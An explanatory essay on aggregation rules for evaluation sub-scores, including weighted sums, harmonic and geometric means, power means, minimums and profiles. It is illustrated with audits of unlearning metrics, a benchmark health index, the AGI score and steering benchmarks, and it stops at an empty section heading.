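# Combining several validity checks into one score: averages, harmonic means, minimums and profiles

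## Validity checks, sub-scores and ways of combining them

A composite score is a single number computed from the results of several separate tests. Development economists use composite scores to rank countries, doctors use them to grade the severity of an illness, and engineers use them to compare computers. AI evaluators use them to rank AI systems and to decide which of their own measuring tools to trust. Someone has to choose the formula for each score. If a tool does well on one test and badly on another, that choice determines how much the bad result lowers the total.

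One example comes from machine unlearning, which modifies a trained language model so that it loses particular data, such as someone's personal details or a copyrighted book, without training a new model from scratch. It is hard to tell from a model's outputs whether unlearning has worked, because the model may stop producing a fact that its weights still encode. Researchers have proposed many metrics for unlearning, but it is unclear which ones to trust. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) audited 20 of them in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They put each metric through three tests and combined the results into an overall score between 0 and 1.

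Two of the 20 metrics, Exact Memorization and Paraphrased Probability, tied with a combined score of 0.782. Exact Memorization is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the correct answer that the model predicts exactly. Paraphrased Probability is the probability that the model assigns to reworded versions of the correct answer. Exact Memorization scored higher on separating models trained on the data from models that never saw it (0.817 against 0.707) and on stability when someone compresses the model (0.984 against 0.853). Paraphrased Probability scored higher on stability when someone retrains the model on the forgotten data (0.899 against 0.605). Although the combined scores are equal, an auditor who expects attackers to retrain the model has good reason to prefer Paraphrased Probability, and one who mainly wants to detect knowledge has good reason to prefer Exact Memorization.

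### How the audit arrives at three numbers

Lee and colleagues took the design from *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods and metrics. To audit a metric, researchers need to be certain what the models they test it on know. Both teams get such models from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 authors. Because the authors are invented, a model can only have learned about them from this data. The portion to forget is a tenth of the set, or 400 question-and-answer pairs.

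The test of *faithfulness* uses 60 models, 30 trained with the portion to forget and 30 trained without it. Dorna and colleagues varied the training material in both groups. Some models in the first group learned the facts from paraphrased answers or long biographies, while some in the second trained on the same questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of celebrities. A metric that responds only to the format of the training text should therefore do poorly. Faithfulness is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random model from the first group gets a higher reading than a random model from the second. Exact Memorization has a faithfulness of 0.817, which means it orders about 735 of the 900 possible pairs correctly. Paraphrased Probability orders about 636 correctly. Random readings would order 450 correctly on average, for a score of 0.5, so metrics rarely score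 below that in practice.

The second test uses *quantization*, a form of compression that stores a model's weights at lower precision, here four bits each. Quantization adds no information about the invented authors, so a good metric should give about the same reading before and after. If *m* is the reading before and *m′* the reading after, Lee and colleagues compute

Q = 1 − |*m′* − *m*| / (|*m′*| + |*m*|).

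A reading that moves from 0.40 to 0.50 gives Q = 0.89, and one that does not move gives 1.

*Relearning*, the third test, is harsher. The auditor trains the unlearned model on the forgotten data again, for one pass. Now the reading ought to rise, because the model is receiving the facts afresh, and the issue is how steeply. For comparison the auditor gives the same training to a "retain model", which never had the data in the first place. If the unlearned model recovers much faster than the retain model learns, the knowledge was probably still in the weights and the metric had failed to register it. Writing Δ for the change in the reading,

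R = 1 − |Δ<sub>unlearned</sub> − Δ<sub>retain</sub>| / (|Δ<sub>unlearned</sub>| + |Δ<sub>retain</sub>|).

If the retain model's reading rises by 0.10 and the unlearned model's by 0.30, R is 0.5.

Lee and colleagues ran both stability tests on a pool of 150 models unlearned with eight different methods. They averaged the results only over models that kept at least 80% of their general usefulness and counted as successfully unlearned under the metric being audited. The second condition is sensible, because there is little reason to stress-test a model that has plainly failed, but it means the stability results of two metrics can come from different sets of models.

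The formulas above revise earlier ones by Dorna and colleagues, which penalised a metric only when its reading rose after quantization, or rose faster than the retain model's after relearning. Lee and colleagues objected that quantization can damage a model's writing. A metric that counts overlapping words then falls for reasons unrelated to knowledge, yet the old formula gave it a perfect score. Exact Memorization and Paraphrased Probability did not tie under the old formulas, scoring 0.80 and 0.73 overall. The pool of unlearned models also changed between the two audits, so the formulas may not account for the whole difference.

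Both teams then combine the three results in two steps. They take the harmonic mean of Q and R to get a robustness score, and the harmonic mean of that with faithfulness, F, to get the overall score:

Overall = 4 / (2/F + 1/Q + 1/R).

Faithfulness carries half the weight in this formula and each kind of stability a quarter. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a high total would require strength on every part. Five of the 20 metrics show the range of outcomes in the audit by Lee and colleagues:

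| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under quantization | Stability under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.782 |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.782 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

Lee and colleagues devised the Unlearning Depth Score, which copies internal activations from the unlearned model into the original model and measures how much worse the original then predicts the answer. Their own metric ranks first in their audit, which calls for some caution, though its lead in faithfulness does not depend on their revised stability formulas. Truth Ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar but wrong one. It has the second-highest faithfulness of all 20 metrics, but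 its relearning result removes most of that advantage. CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares the geometry of two models' internal representations, and has the best result of the 20 under quantization and the worst under relearning.

### Validity, and what a check can establish

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score. The definition comes from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. On this view, which is common but not universal among measurement theorists, a score is valid only for a particular claim, since the same score can support one claim and fail to support another. The paper gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its accuracy is fair evidence that it can also solve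 linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Similarly, a low Exact Memorization reading is good evidence that a model no longer reproduces an answer word for word, but it may not be evidence that the knowledge has left the weights, which is the stronger claim the audit is meant to examine.

A *check* is a test of whether a metric, benchmark or system meets one criterion. A *sub-score* is the numerical result of one check, usually on a scale from 0 (fails) to 1 (passes fully). The audit therefore has three checks and yields three sub-scores per metric.

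Two of the three checks concern stability, which sounds more like reliability but bears on validity here because the reading "this knowledge is gone" has consequences. If it is true, compression should not bring the knowledge back, and retraining should not restore it unusually fast. A metric whose readings break these expectations provides weaker evidence for that interpretation. *AutoMetrics* (2025), on automatically generated evaluators, similarly treats a metric's sensitivity and its stability under harmless rewording as evidence of construct validity, meaning that the metric captures the abstract quality it is supposed to capture. Stability alone is not enough, because, as Dorna and colleagues point out, a metric that always returned the same value would be perfectly robust and entirely unfaithful. Even a full set of good sub-scores does not establish validity, since Salaudeen and colleagues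 stress that no single checklist resolves every question about it.

An *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns sub-scores into a composite score. The nested harmonic mean is one rule, and a plain average of the same three sub-scores is another. The plain average would break the tie, giving 0.820 for Paraphrased Probability and 0.802 for Exact Memorization. Other rules reorder the rest of the 20 as well. A *profile* is the full list of sub-scores, uncombined. Each row of the table contains a profile in its three middle columns and a composite score in the last.

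### Metrics, benchmarks and AI systems

Evaluators apply this machinery to three kinds of object, and a composite score means something different for each.

A composite score for a *metric* helps researchers choose which metric to use. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the faithfulness, quantization and relearning checks on 13 metrics for models that handle images as well as text. Truth Ratio scored 0.992 for stability under relearning in that audit, compared with 0.234 in Lee and colleagues' audit. The two audits use different models and data, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a sub-score is not a fixed trait of a metric.

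The composite score for a *benchmark*, a set of tasks on which evaluators compare many models, rates the benchmark itself. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, scored 15 benchmarks on three checks. Consistency measures whether a benchmark ranks models in the same order as its peers. Discriminability measures how far apart it spreads the models, and alignment measures how rarely a smaller model correctly answers a question that a larger model from the same family gets wrong. Consistency is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, but Qian and colleagues give the other two a range of 0 to 1, so they add 1 to the correlation and halve the result. This is an example of *normalisation*, which means rescaling sub-scores measured in different units to a common range. As a result, a benchmark whose ranking is unrelated to those of its peers enters the sum with a consistency score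 of 0.5.

Qian and colleagues then add up 0.3 times consistency, 0.3 times discriminability and 0.4 times alignment. Two mathematics benchmarks in their table, AMC 22-24 and MATH-500, both total 0.55 after rounding. Both have a correlation of 0.70 with their peers, which normalisation turns into a consistency score of 0.85. AMC 22-24 scores 0.36 for discriminability and 0.46 for alignment, while MATH-500 scores 0.16 and 0.62. Someone who needs to tell strong models apart would want AMC 22-24, but couldn't tell that from the total.

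For an *AI system*, the composite score can affect whether people adopt the system or the method that produced it. Chen and colleagues score models after unlearning on how well they forget, how useful they remain and how well they withstand attempts to recover or expose the data, then take the arithmetic mean of the three scores. Gradient ascent, a method that trains the model in reverse on the data to forget, scored 0.774 for forgetting and 0.881 for robustness but only 0.066 for usefulness, which means that the model had lost most of its other abilities. Its composite score was still 0.574, higher than the 0.546 for SMFA, a method that scored more than twice as high for usefulness (0.148).

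This is *compensation*, where a high sub-score on one check makes up for a low one on another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mean allows it and advise reading the total alongside its components. They suspect that gradient ascent is robust partly because it damages the model, since a model that can barely answer anything reveals little under attack. The amount of compensation depends on the rule used to combine the sub-scores. Dorna and colleagues score unlearned models with a harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and usefulness. In their comparison, a method called GradDiff scores 0.97 for forgetting and 0.79 for usefulness but only 0.003 for privacy, so its combined score is 0.009.

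The three kinds of object are also linked, because one composite score can determine what goes into another. Dorna and colleagues used their audit of metrics to choose four memorization metrics, including Exact Memorization and Paraphrased Probability, and then combined them into the forgetting sub-score they use to rank unlearning methods. A different aggregation rule in the audit could have led to a different set of metrics, and so changed the scores people use to choose a method.

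### Four positions

Supporters of the arithmetic mean think evaluators should add up sub-scores and let strengths offset weaknesses at a stated rate. Chen and colleagues use this rule, and Qian and colleagues use it with unequal weights. Supporters of the harmonic or geometric mean also want one number, but they want imbalance to lower it, as Dorna and colleagues do when they ask for strong performance in every part. Supporters of the minimum use the lowest sub-score as the overall score. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, recommend this as the default for safety-critical evaluation, though their main request is that evaluators declare whichever rule they use. Supporters of the profile report each check separately. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue for this when AI models grade other models' output, because they think no single number can separate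 a valid judge from a broken one.

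## The case for the arithmetic mean

The weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each sub-score by a weight and adds up the results. With *n* checks, sub-scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub> and weights that sum to 1, the composite score is

C = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*s*<sub>n</sub>.

Equal weights give the ordinary average. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) criticizes the rule but still describes it as standard practice for economic indices.

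The arithmetic mean is popular partly because anyone with the sub-scores and weights can recompute the total by hand. It also treats every improvement alike. Raising a sub-score by 0.10 adds 0.10 times its weight to the total, regardless of the system's previous score on that check or its scores on the others. With the minimum, only progress on the weakest check can raise the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects the minimum partly for this reason, although he does not favor the arithmetic mean either.

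Averaging also reduces measurement error. Suppose each sub-score is off by a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors are independent. The variance of their sum is *n*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so the standard error of the average is

√(*n*σ² / *n*²) = σ / √*n*.

If single sub-scores are typically off by 0.10 and their errors are independent, an average of four is off by about 0.05 and an average of ten by about 0.03. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average is σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*), where σ is the standard error of a single sub-score. This never falls below σ√ρ. With ρ = 0.3, an average of ten is still off by about 0.06. Some correlation is likely in AI evaluation because checks often share models, data or graders, and averaging doesn't reduce an error common to all the checks.

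Finally, with an arithmetic mean, a zero on one check does not erase the other scores. Under Dorna and colleagues' harmonic mean, GradDiff's privacy result reduced its total almost to zero, despite high sub-scores for forgetting and usefulness. A method with the same privacy result and only 0.10 for each of the other two would get nearly the same total. The arithmetic means are 0.59 and 0.07, so a reader can tell the two methods apart. However, 0.59 may not be a sensible grade for a method that fails on privacy.

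### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses an equal-weight average to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI with the range and level of mental skill of a well-educated adult. Its list of skills comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10 points to a total out of 100.

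| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Fourati quotes 58% for GPT-5, but the domain scores here add up to 57%. The table shows how easily a sum can be broken down by domain. Of the 30-point gap between the two models, 7 points come from reasoning, 6 each from mathematics and hearing, and none from long-term memory.

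Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the list of domains beforehand also prevents a system from passing by doing well on a convenient subset, because the developer can't quietly drop the domains where it fails.

They also warn that the total, which they provide "for convenience", could mislead, because a sum can hide failure in a capability that others depend on. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Such a system would have a form of amnesia, and its practical abilities would fall well short of what 90% suggests. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with using an average. *AGI's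 Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which shares a co-author with the definition, similarly concedes that the whole system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link".

The definition of AGI doesn't let a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another, though, because it requires 100%, and no system can average 100% without full marks in every domain. Khoja and Hiscott base a forecast on a total above 95%, which still requires more than half marks in every domain, because each domain is worth 10 points and a system can lose fewer than 5 overall. The choice of mean matters much more in the middle of the scale, where GPT-5 scores. Its total falls sharply under Fourati's stricter means, and to about zero under the strictest ones.

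### The Benchmark Health Index

In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 158 benchmarks using a weighted sum of three components. They collected results from the technical reports of 117 language models released between January 2025 and April 2026.

*Discrimination* measures how well a benchmark separates models. It combines the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of scores with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than a small noise threshold.

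*Headroom*, also called anti-saturation, measures how much of the benchmark remains unsolved. Four-fifths of the weight goes to 1 minus the average model score, with stronger models counting for more in the average. The other fifth goes to the headroom that would remain in 30 days if the recent trend in scores continued.

*Adoption*, which Zhu and colleagues call impact, measures how widely developers report results on the benchmark, again giving stronger models more weight. It is the square root of the weighted share of models with a reported result. To avoid circularity, they estimate each model's strength from its win rate against other models on all the other benchmarks.

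They then let the data set the weights, using a method called CRITIC. It gives a component more weight if benchmarks differ widely on it and if it doesn't duplicate the other components. For component *j*, with standard deviation σ<sub>j</sub> and correlation *r*<sub>jk</sub> with component *k*, the method computes

I<sub>j</sub> = σ<sub>j</sub> × Σ<sub>k</sub> (1 − *r*<sub>jk</sub>)

and divides each result by the sum of all three. The weights came out at 32.63% for discrimination, 35.74% for headroom and 31.63% for adoption.

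That is close to a third each, and the elaborate method seems to have gained little over a plain average. Zhu and colleagues report that CRITIC gives more stable rankings than equal weights, and it did when they added random noise to the scores. At the highest noise level, the CRITIC ranking had a correlation of 0.858 with the original, against 0.843 for equal weights. When they removed models at random instead, the two methods did about equally well, and equal weights were slightly ahead (0.930 against 0.926) once 60% of the models were gone.

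### A nearly exhausted benchmark in 16th place

AIME 2025 consists of problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Language models have nearly exhausted it, and its headroom is only 0.1154. Even so, it ranks 16th of 158:

0.3263 × 0.6923 + 0.3574 × 0.1154 + 0.3163 × 0.7194
= 0.22590 + 0.04124 + 0.22755 = 0.4947.

Headroom supplies about 8% of the total. If it were zero and the weights stayed the same, AIME 2025 would score 0.453 and rank 33rd, still in the top quarter.

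| Rank | Benchmark | Discrimination | Headroom | Adoption | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.661 | 0.630 | 0.771 | 0.685 |
| 16 | AIME 2025 | 0.692 | 0.115 | 0.719 | 0.495 |
| 17 | VitaBench | 0.638 | 0.585 | 0.245 | 0.494 |
| 140 | GSM8K | 0.392 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| 157 | EgoSchema | 0.000 | 0.253 | 0.119 | 0.128 |

VitaBench, which tests AI agents on everyday service tasks, is one place lower. It has five times the headroom, but results had been reported for only five models, compared with 61 for AIME 2025. Someone choosing a benchmark for next year's models would probably prefer VitaBench.

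AIME 2025's discrimination score covers every model since early 2025, and much of the spread probably comes from the weaker ones. This weakens the defence someone could make that the benchmark still separates models well. AIME 2026, a newer edition with results from six models, has a discrimination score of only 0.267 and ranks 146th in the index.

Zhu and colleagues have evidence that the index works overall. Seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated average 0.225, and five that remain in use for the strongest models average 0.605. They rightly call this face validity, meaning that the results look plausible. This comparison is a weak test of the averaging rule, because most of the saturated benchmarks score poorly on adoption as well as headroom. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has slightly less headroom than AIME 2025, but it ranks 140th mainly because its other two sub-scores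 are much lower. A fairer test of compensation would use benchmarks that, like AIME 2025, fail on one component and do well on the rest.

EgoSchema, a test of video understanding, is a better example in favor of the mean. Its discrimination score is exactly zero, partly because the scaling gives zero to whichever benchmark has the lowest spread. Only three models had reported a result on it. It would be rash to ignore its other two sub-scores on that evidence, and the mean still counts them.

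### What a weight means in a sum

It is natural to read a weight of 36% as a statement that headroom is slightly more important than adoption. Munda and Nardo show that a weight in a sum can't mean this. Suppose the sub-score on check *j* falls by one unit. To keep the total unchanged, the sub-score on check *r* must rise by

*w*<sub>j</sub> / *w*<sub>r</sub>.

This ratio is the same at every level of both sub-scores, so the weights set a fixed rate of exchange between checks. In the Benchmark Health Index, a loss of 0.10 in headroom lowers the score as much as a loss of 0.113 in adoption (0.10 × 0.3574 / 0.3163), whether the benchmark has plenty of headroom left or almost none.

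The rate of exchange between two variables depends on their units, even when their relative importance stays the same. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index in which one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP. In a country with a million inhabitants, that equals 100 euros of GDP per person. Switching to GDP per person therefore changes the ratio of the weights from 100 million to 100, although protecting species is as important as before. Rescaling both variables to a common range doesn't remove the problem, because the rate then depends on the highest or lowest values in the data.

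The Benchmark Health Index has the same difficulty. Zhu and colleagues recomputed it in June 2026 with 16 more models and a net 27 more benchmarks. Headroom's weight rose to 37.45% and adoption's fell to 29.83%, so offsetting a loss of 0.10 in headroom now takes a gain of 0.126 in adoption instead of 0.113. The new data changed this trade-off without anyone deciding that headroom had become more valuable. CRITIC measures how much benchmarks vary on a component and how far that component overlaps with the others, not how much of one component an evaluator should give up for another.

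Munda and Nardo accept one way of setting weights for a sum, which is to ask evaluators directly for the exchange rates between checks. Suppose an evaluator considers two benchmarks equally good, and the only differences are that one has 0.20 more headroom and the other has 0.30 more adoption. Then 0.20 times the weight of headroom must equal 0.30 times the weight of adoption, so headroom needs 1.5 times the weight. With *n* checks, *n* − 1 such judgements determine all the weights. This is harder than assigning percentages by feel, and it requires precise sub-scores. If evaluators want weights to express importance, Munda and Nardo argue, they should give up the sum and compare candidates in pairs, counting each check's weight towards whichever candidate scores better on it. Such a rule discards the size of the differences, which supporters of the mean want to keep.

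The argument seems mathematically correct to me, but it is less damaging to the mean than it first appears, because an evaluator can openly treat the weights as exchange rates and defend them. It is harder to say whether any constant rate is reasonable when a sub-score gets close to zero.

### Adjusting the weights or publishing the components

Defenders have two replies to a case like AIME 2025. The first is to change the weights. If headroom counted for half of the index and the other two components for a quarter each, AIME 2025 would fall from 16th to 39th. But the new weights would apply to every benchmark, and raising the weight of one component reduces the penalty for weakness in the others. NL2Repo, which tests AI agents on writing whole software projects, would rise from 60th to 28th, despite a discrimination score of 0.327 and reported results from only three models.

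The weights in an average can at least reflect the user's priorities. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, criticises plain averages for ignoring what the user cares about. Steinle's method draws many random sets of weights centred on the user's priorities, computes a weighted sum for each set, and counts how often each model comes first. In a comparison of eight language models, example weights favouring robustness put GPT-4 first, while equal weights and weights favouring low toxicity put Llama-2 first. The method makes disagreement about priorities visible, but each weighted sum still lets strengths offset weaknesses at a constant rate.

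The other reply to the charge that averaging destroys information is to publish the components next to the total. Zhu and colleagues list all three for every benchmark, so readers can see the weakness of AIME 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the full cognitive profile as well as the AGI score. Other researchers can then reuse the components. For example, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) regroups the domain scores into two broader dimensions and leaves out vision and hearing. This is a good reply, but it helps only readers who look past the total. It doesn't help with ranking, because a ranking still has to place AIME 2025 above or below VitaBench.

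## The case for harmonic and geometric means

Evaluators who want a single number but object to AIME 2025's 16th place can keep the weights and change the formula. With the Benchmark Health Index's sub-scores and weights, a harmonic mean produces scores of 0.25 for AIME 2025 and 0.41 for VitaBench, and a geometric mean produces 0.37 and 0.46. The weighted sum scored the two almost equally. Under both alternative formulas, losing a point on a sub-score lowers the total more when that sub-score is already low, whereas in a weighted sum each lost point has the same effect.

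### The power mean

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all belong to a family called the power means. For *n* sub-scores and an exponent *p*,

M<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>.

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, *n* divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the sub-scores. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0 because it contains 1/*p*, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the sub-scores. (For *p* near 0, *s*<sup>p</sup> is close to 1 + *p* ln *s*, so the expression approaches the exponential of the average logarithm.) As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest sub-score. To weight the checks, an evaluator replaces the plain average inside the brackets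 with a weighted one.

Three sub-scores of 0.70 give 0.70 whatever the exponent. Sub-scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 also average 0.70, but here the result depends on *p*:

| Rule | *p* | Composite score | Fall in the weak check that a strong check can offset by rising from 0.90 to 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.700 | from 0.30 to 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.624 | from 0.30 to 0.27 |
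| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.540 | from 0.30 to 0.29 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.300 | none |

The last column measures compensation directly. A perfect result on one strong check offsets a drop of 0.10 on the weak check under the arithmetic mean, but only about 0.01 under the harmonic mean. Exponents below −1 are rare in practice, but they give composite scores between those in the last two rows, such as 0.37 for *p* = −5 and 0.33 for *p* = −10.

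### Why the weakest check counts most

Calculus shows how strongly the harmonic mean responds to each sub-score. Write H = *n*/S, where S is the sum of the reciprocals. A small rise in *s*<sub>j</sub> changes S at the rate −1/*s*<sub>j</sub>², and a change in S changes H at the rate −*n*/S². Multiplying the two rates and replacing S with *n*/H gives

∂H/∂*s*<sub>j</sub> = H² / (*n* *s*<sub>j</sub>²).

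In the example, H is 0.54, so the rate is 1.08 for the weak check and 0.12 for each strong one. A small improvement on the weak check raises H nine times as much as the same improvement on a strong check, because the strong sub-score is three times as high and the formula squares that ratio. The geometric mean doesn't square the ratio, so its rates are 0.69 and 0.23. With the arithmetic mean, the rate is 0.33 for every check.

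For any exponent *p*, the exchange rate between a strong check *r* and a weak check *j* is (*s*<sub>r</sub>/*s*<sub>j</sub>)<sup>1−p</sup>. This deals with the worry that a constant rate makes little sense when a sub-score nears zero, but someone still has to defend the new rate. An evaluator who chooses the harmonic mean accepts a rate of nine to one in this example, and it's hard to find a paper that argues for nine over three or twenty.

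The harmonic mean also cannot exceed *n* times the lowest of *n* sub-scores. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, GradDiff's composite score was 0.009, three times its privacy score of 0.003, and perfect scores for forgetting and usefulness would hardly have changed it. The geometric mean is much more lenient and would give 0.14 for two perfect sub-scores and one of 0.003.

A mean that is more sensitive to the weakest check is also more sensitive to errors in measuring that check. If each of the three sub-scores in the example has an independent standard error of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.029 for the arithmetic mean, 0.038 for the geometric mean and 0.055 for the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is less precise than a single sub-score, and averaging no longer reduces the error, because nearly all the variation comes from the lowest sub-score.

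### Strategies that pass one check for free

Defenders of the harmonic mean usually justify it by pointing to a trivial strategy that gets full marks on some checks without doing anything useful. The oldest example comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. *Recall* is the share of relevant documents that a system finds, and *precision* is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. *Evaluation*, a chapter in a textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen, uses the two together to measure a system's effectiveness, which is its ability to retrieve relevant documents while holding back the rest.

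Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, of which 10 are relevant. A system that returns the whole collection has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.001. The arithmetic mean of the two is 0.50, which is misleadingly high for a system that hasn't searched, while the harmonic mean is 0.002.

Van Rijsbergen reached the harmonic form in the 1970s by setting out conditions that a measure of effectiveness should satisfy, using the mathematical theory of measurement. He called the result plausible, and counted the simple sum of precision and recall among the ad hoc measures that nobody could justify rationally. His version includes a parameter *b*, with which users state how much they care about recall:

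F<sub>b</sub> = (1 + *b*²) / (*b*²/recall + 1/precision).

Setting *b* = 1 gives the *F-measure*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *F∗* (2020) describes its spread from information retrieval to machine learning, computer vision and language processing, where researchers use it especially when one class is much rarer than the other. Habit may explain part of that spread. Christen, Hand and Kirielle, who reviewed the measure's history, warn that different performance measures can lead researchers to choose very different classifiers, so the choice of measure should depend on the objective.

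The F-measure has a justification that most other harmonic means lack. Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of relevant documents found. Their harmonic mean, F, is that number divided by the average of two totals, the documents returned and the relevant documents in the collection. Averaging these totals is debatable, since one describes the system's guesses and the other describes the collection, but the result is still a ratio of counts. Fluency and relevance ratings have no common numerator, so their harmonic mean lacks this justification.

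Those are the kinds of ratings that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, combine. Their benchmark tests *steering*, which means making a language model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers, often by altering its internal activations. Another language model judges each answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for responding to the instruction and for fluency. The score for the answer is

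3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. Only five results are possible. Three 2s give 2, two 2s and a 1 give 1.5, one 2 and two 1s give 1.2, three 1s give 1, and everything else gives 0. Of the 27 combinations of ratings, 19 contain a zero.

The trivial strategy here is not to steer the model. It will then usually write a fluent, relevant answer without the concept, which gets 0 for the concept and 2 each for relevance and fluency. A plain average would give that answer 1.33 out of 2, more than a steered answer with three 1s would get. Wu and colleagues also use the score to tune each method. They try several steering strengths, pick the best on half of the instructions and report results on the other half. With a plain average, they could end up picking a strength too weak to do anything.

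The order of averaging also matters. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, take a harmonic mean for each answer, then an ordinary mean over the answers. If a method produces two answers, each rated on concept, instruction and fluency, one might be fluent and relevant but lack the concept (0, 2, 2), while the other includes the concept and follows the instruction but is unreadable (2, 2, 0). Both answers score 0, so the method does too. Averaging each rating across the answers first would give 1, 2 and 1, and a harmonic mean of 1.2. Taking the harmonic mean first is better for steering, because a user reads one answer at a time.

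However, the judge's zeros need to be correct. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers with a concept rating of 0 even though the topic closely or completely matched the requested concept. In a small trial, students also tended to give higher scores than the judge on some of the ratings, though there was no clear evidence of bias. If the judge wrongly gives a concept rating of 0 to one in ten perfect answers, the average falls from 2 to 1.8. With an arithmetic mean for each answer, it would fall only to 1.93.

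Some evaluators handle noisy judges by giving more weight to confident ratings, which is a different aim from penalizing weakness. *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models* (Oi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) introduces a metric, HarmonicEval, that does this. Despite its name, it is a weighted arithmetic mean, and a rating gets more weight when the judging model's probabilities for the possible ratings are less spread out. In one example, a caption that mistakes a mango for a pineapple gets 1 out of 5 for correctness, 2 for completeness, 4 for clarity, 4 for fluency and 5 for conciseness. The plain average of these ratings is 3.2, while their harmonic mean would be 2.3. HarmonicEval's weighting matched human choices 73.4% of the time, against 72.6% for equal weights, but it does not specifically prevent high ratings for the writing from offsetting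 a low rating for correctness.

### The constant metric, worked through

In the audit of unlearning metrics, the trivial strategy is the constant metric that Dorna and colleagues warn about, but their formula only partly guards against it. A constant reading ties every pair of models, which gives it a faithfulness of 0.5. If the constant metric gets 1 on both stability checks, its overall score is

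4 / (2/0.5 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 0.667.

An arithmetic mean with the same weights would give 0.75, so the harmonic mean lowers the score by less than 0.1. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, a score of 0.667 would put the constant metric ahead of five of the 20 real ones, including Truth Ratio. The harmonic mean works in the retrieval and steering examples because the trivial strategy scores at or near zero on the check it fails. Rescaling faithfulness so that chance performance counts as 0 would have the same effect here, giving the constant metric an overall score of 0.

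### Averaging over the exponent

Choosing a single exponent is hard to justify, and Fourati avoids it by averaging over many. The coherence-based measure of AGI applies the power mean to the ten domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues for every *p* from −1 to 1, and takes the average height of the resulting curve:

AGI<sub>AUC</sub> = ½ ∫<sub>−1</sub><sup>1</sup> M<sub>p</sub> d*p*.

Fourati argues that a mind's abilities depend on one another, so general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", a reasonable level in every domain. The arithmetic mean gives too high a score when some domains are weak, while the harmonic mean reduces real but uneven progress almost to nothing. A flat, high curve indicates balanced abilities, and a steep one indicates a specialist.

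Fourati uses the first version of the domain scores, in which GPT-5 has 5 points for working memory instead of 4 and a total of 58%. GPT-5's score falls to 50% at *p* = 0.5 and 16% at *p* = 0, and rounds to zero at −0.5 and −1. Its average over the whole range is 24%. GPT-4 has a total of 27% and an average of 7%.

### The floor problem

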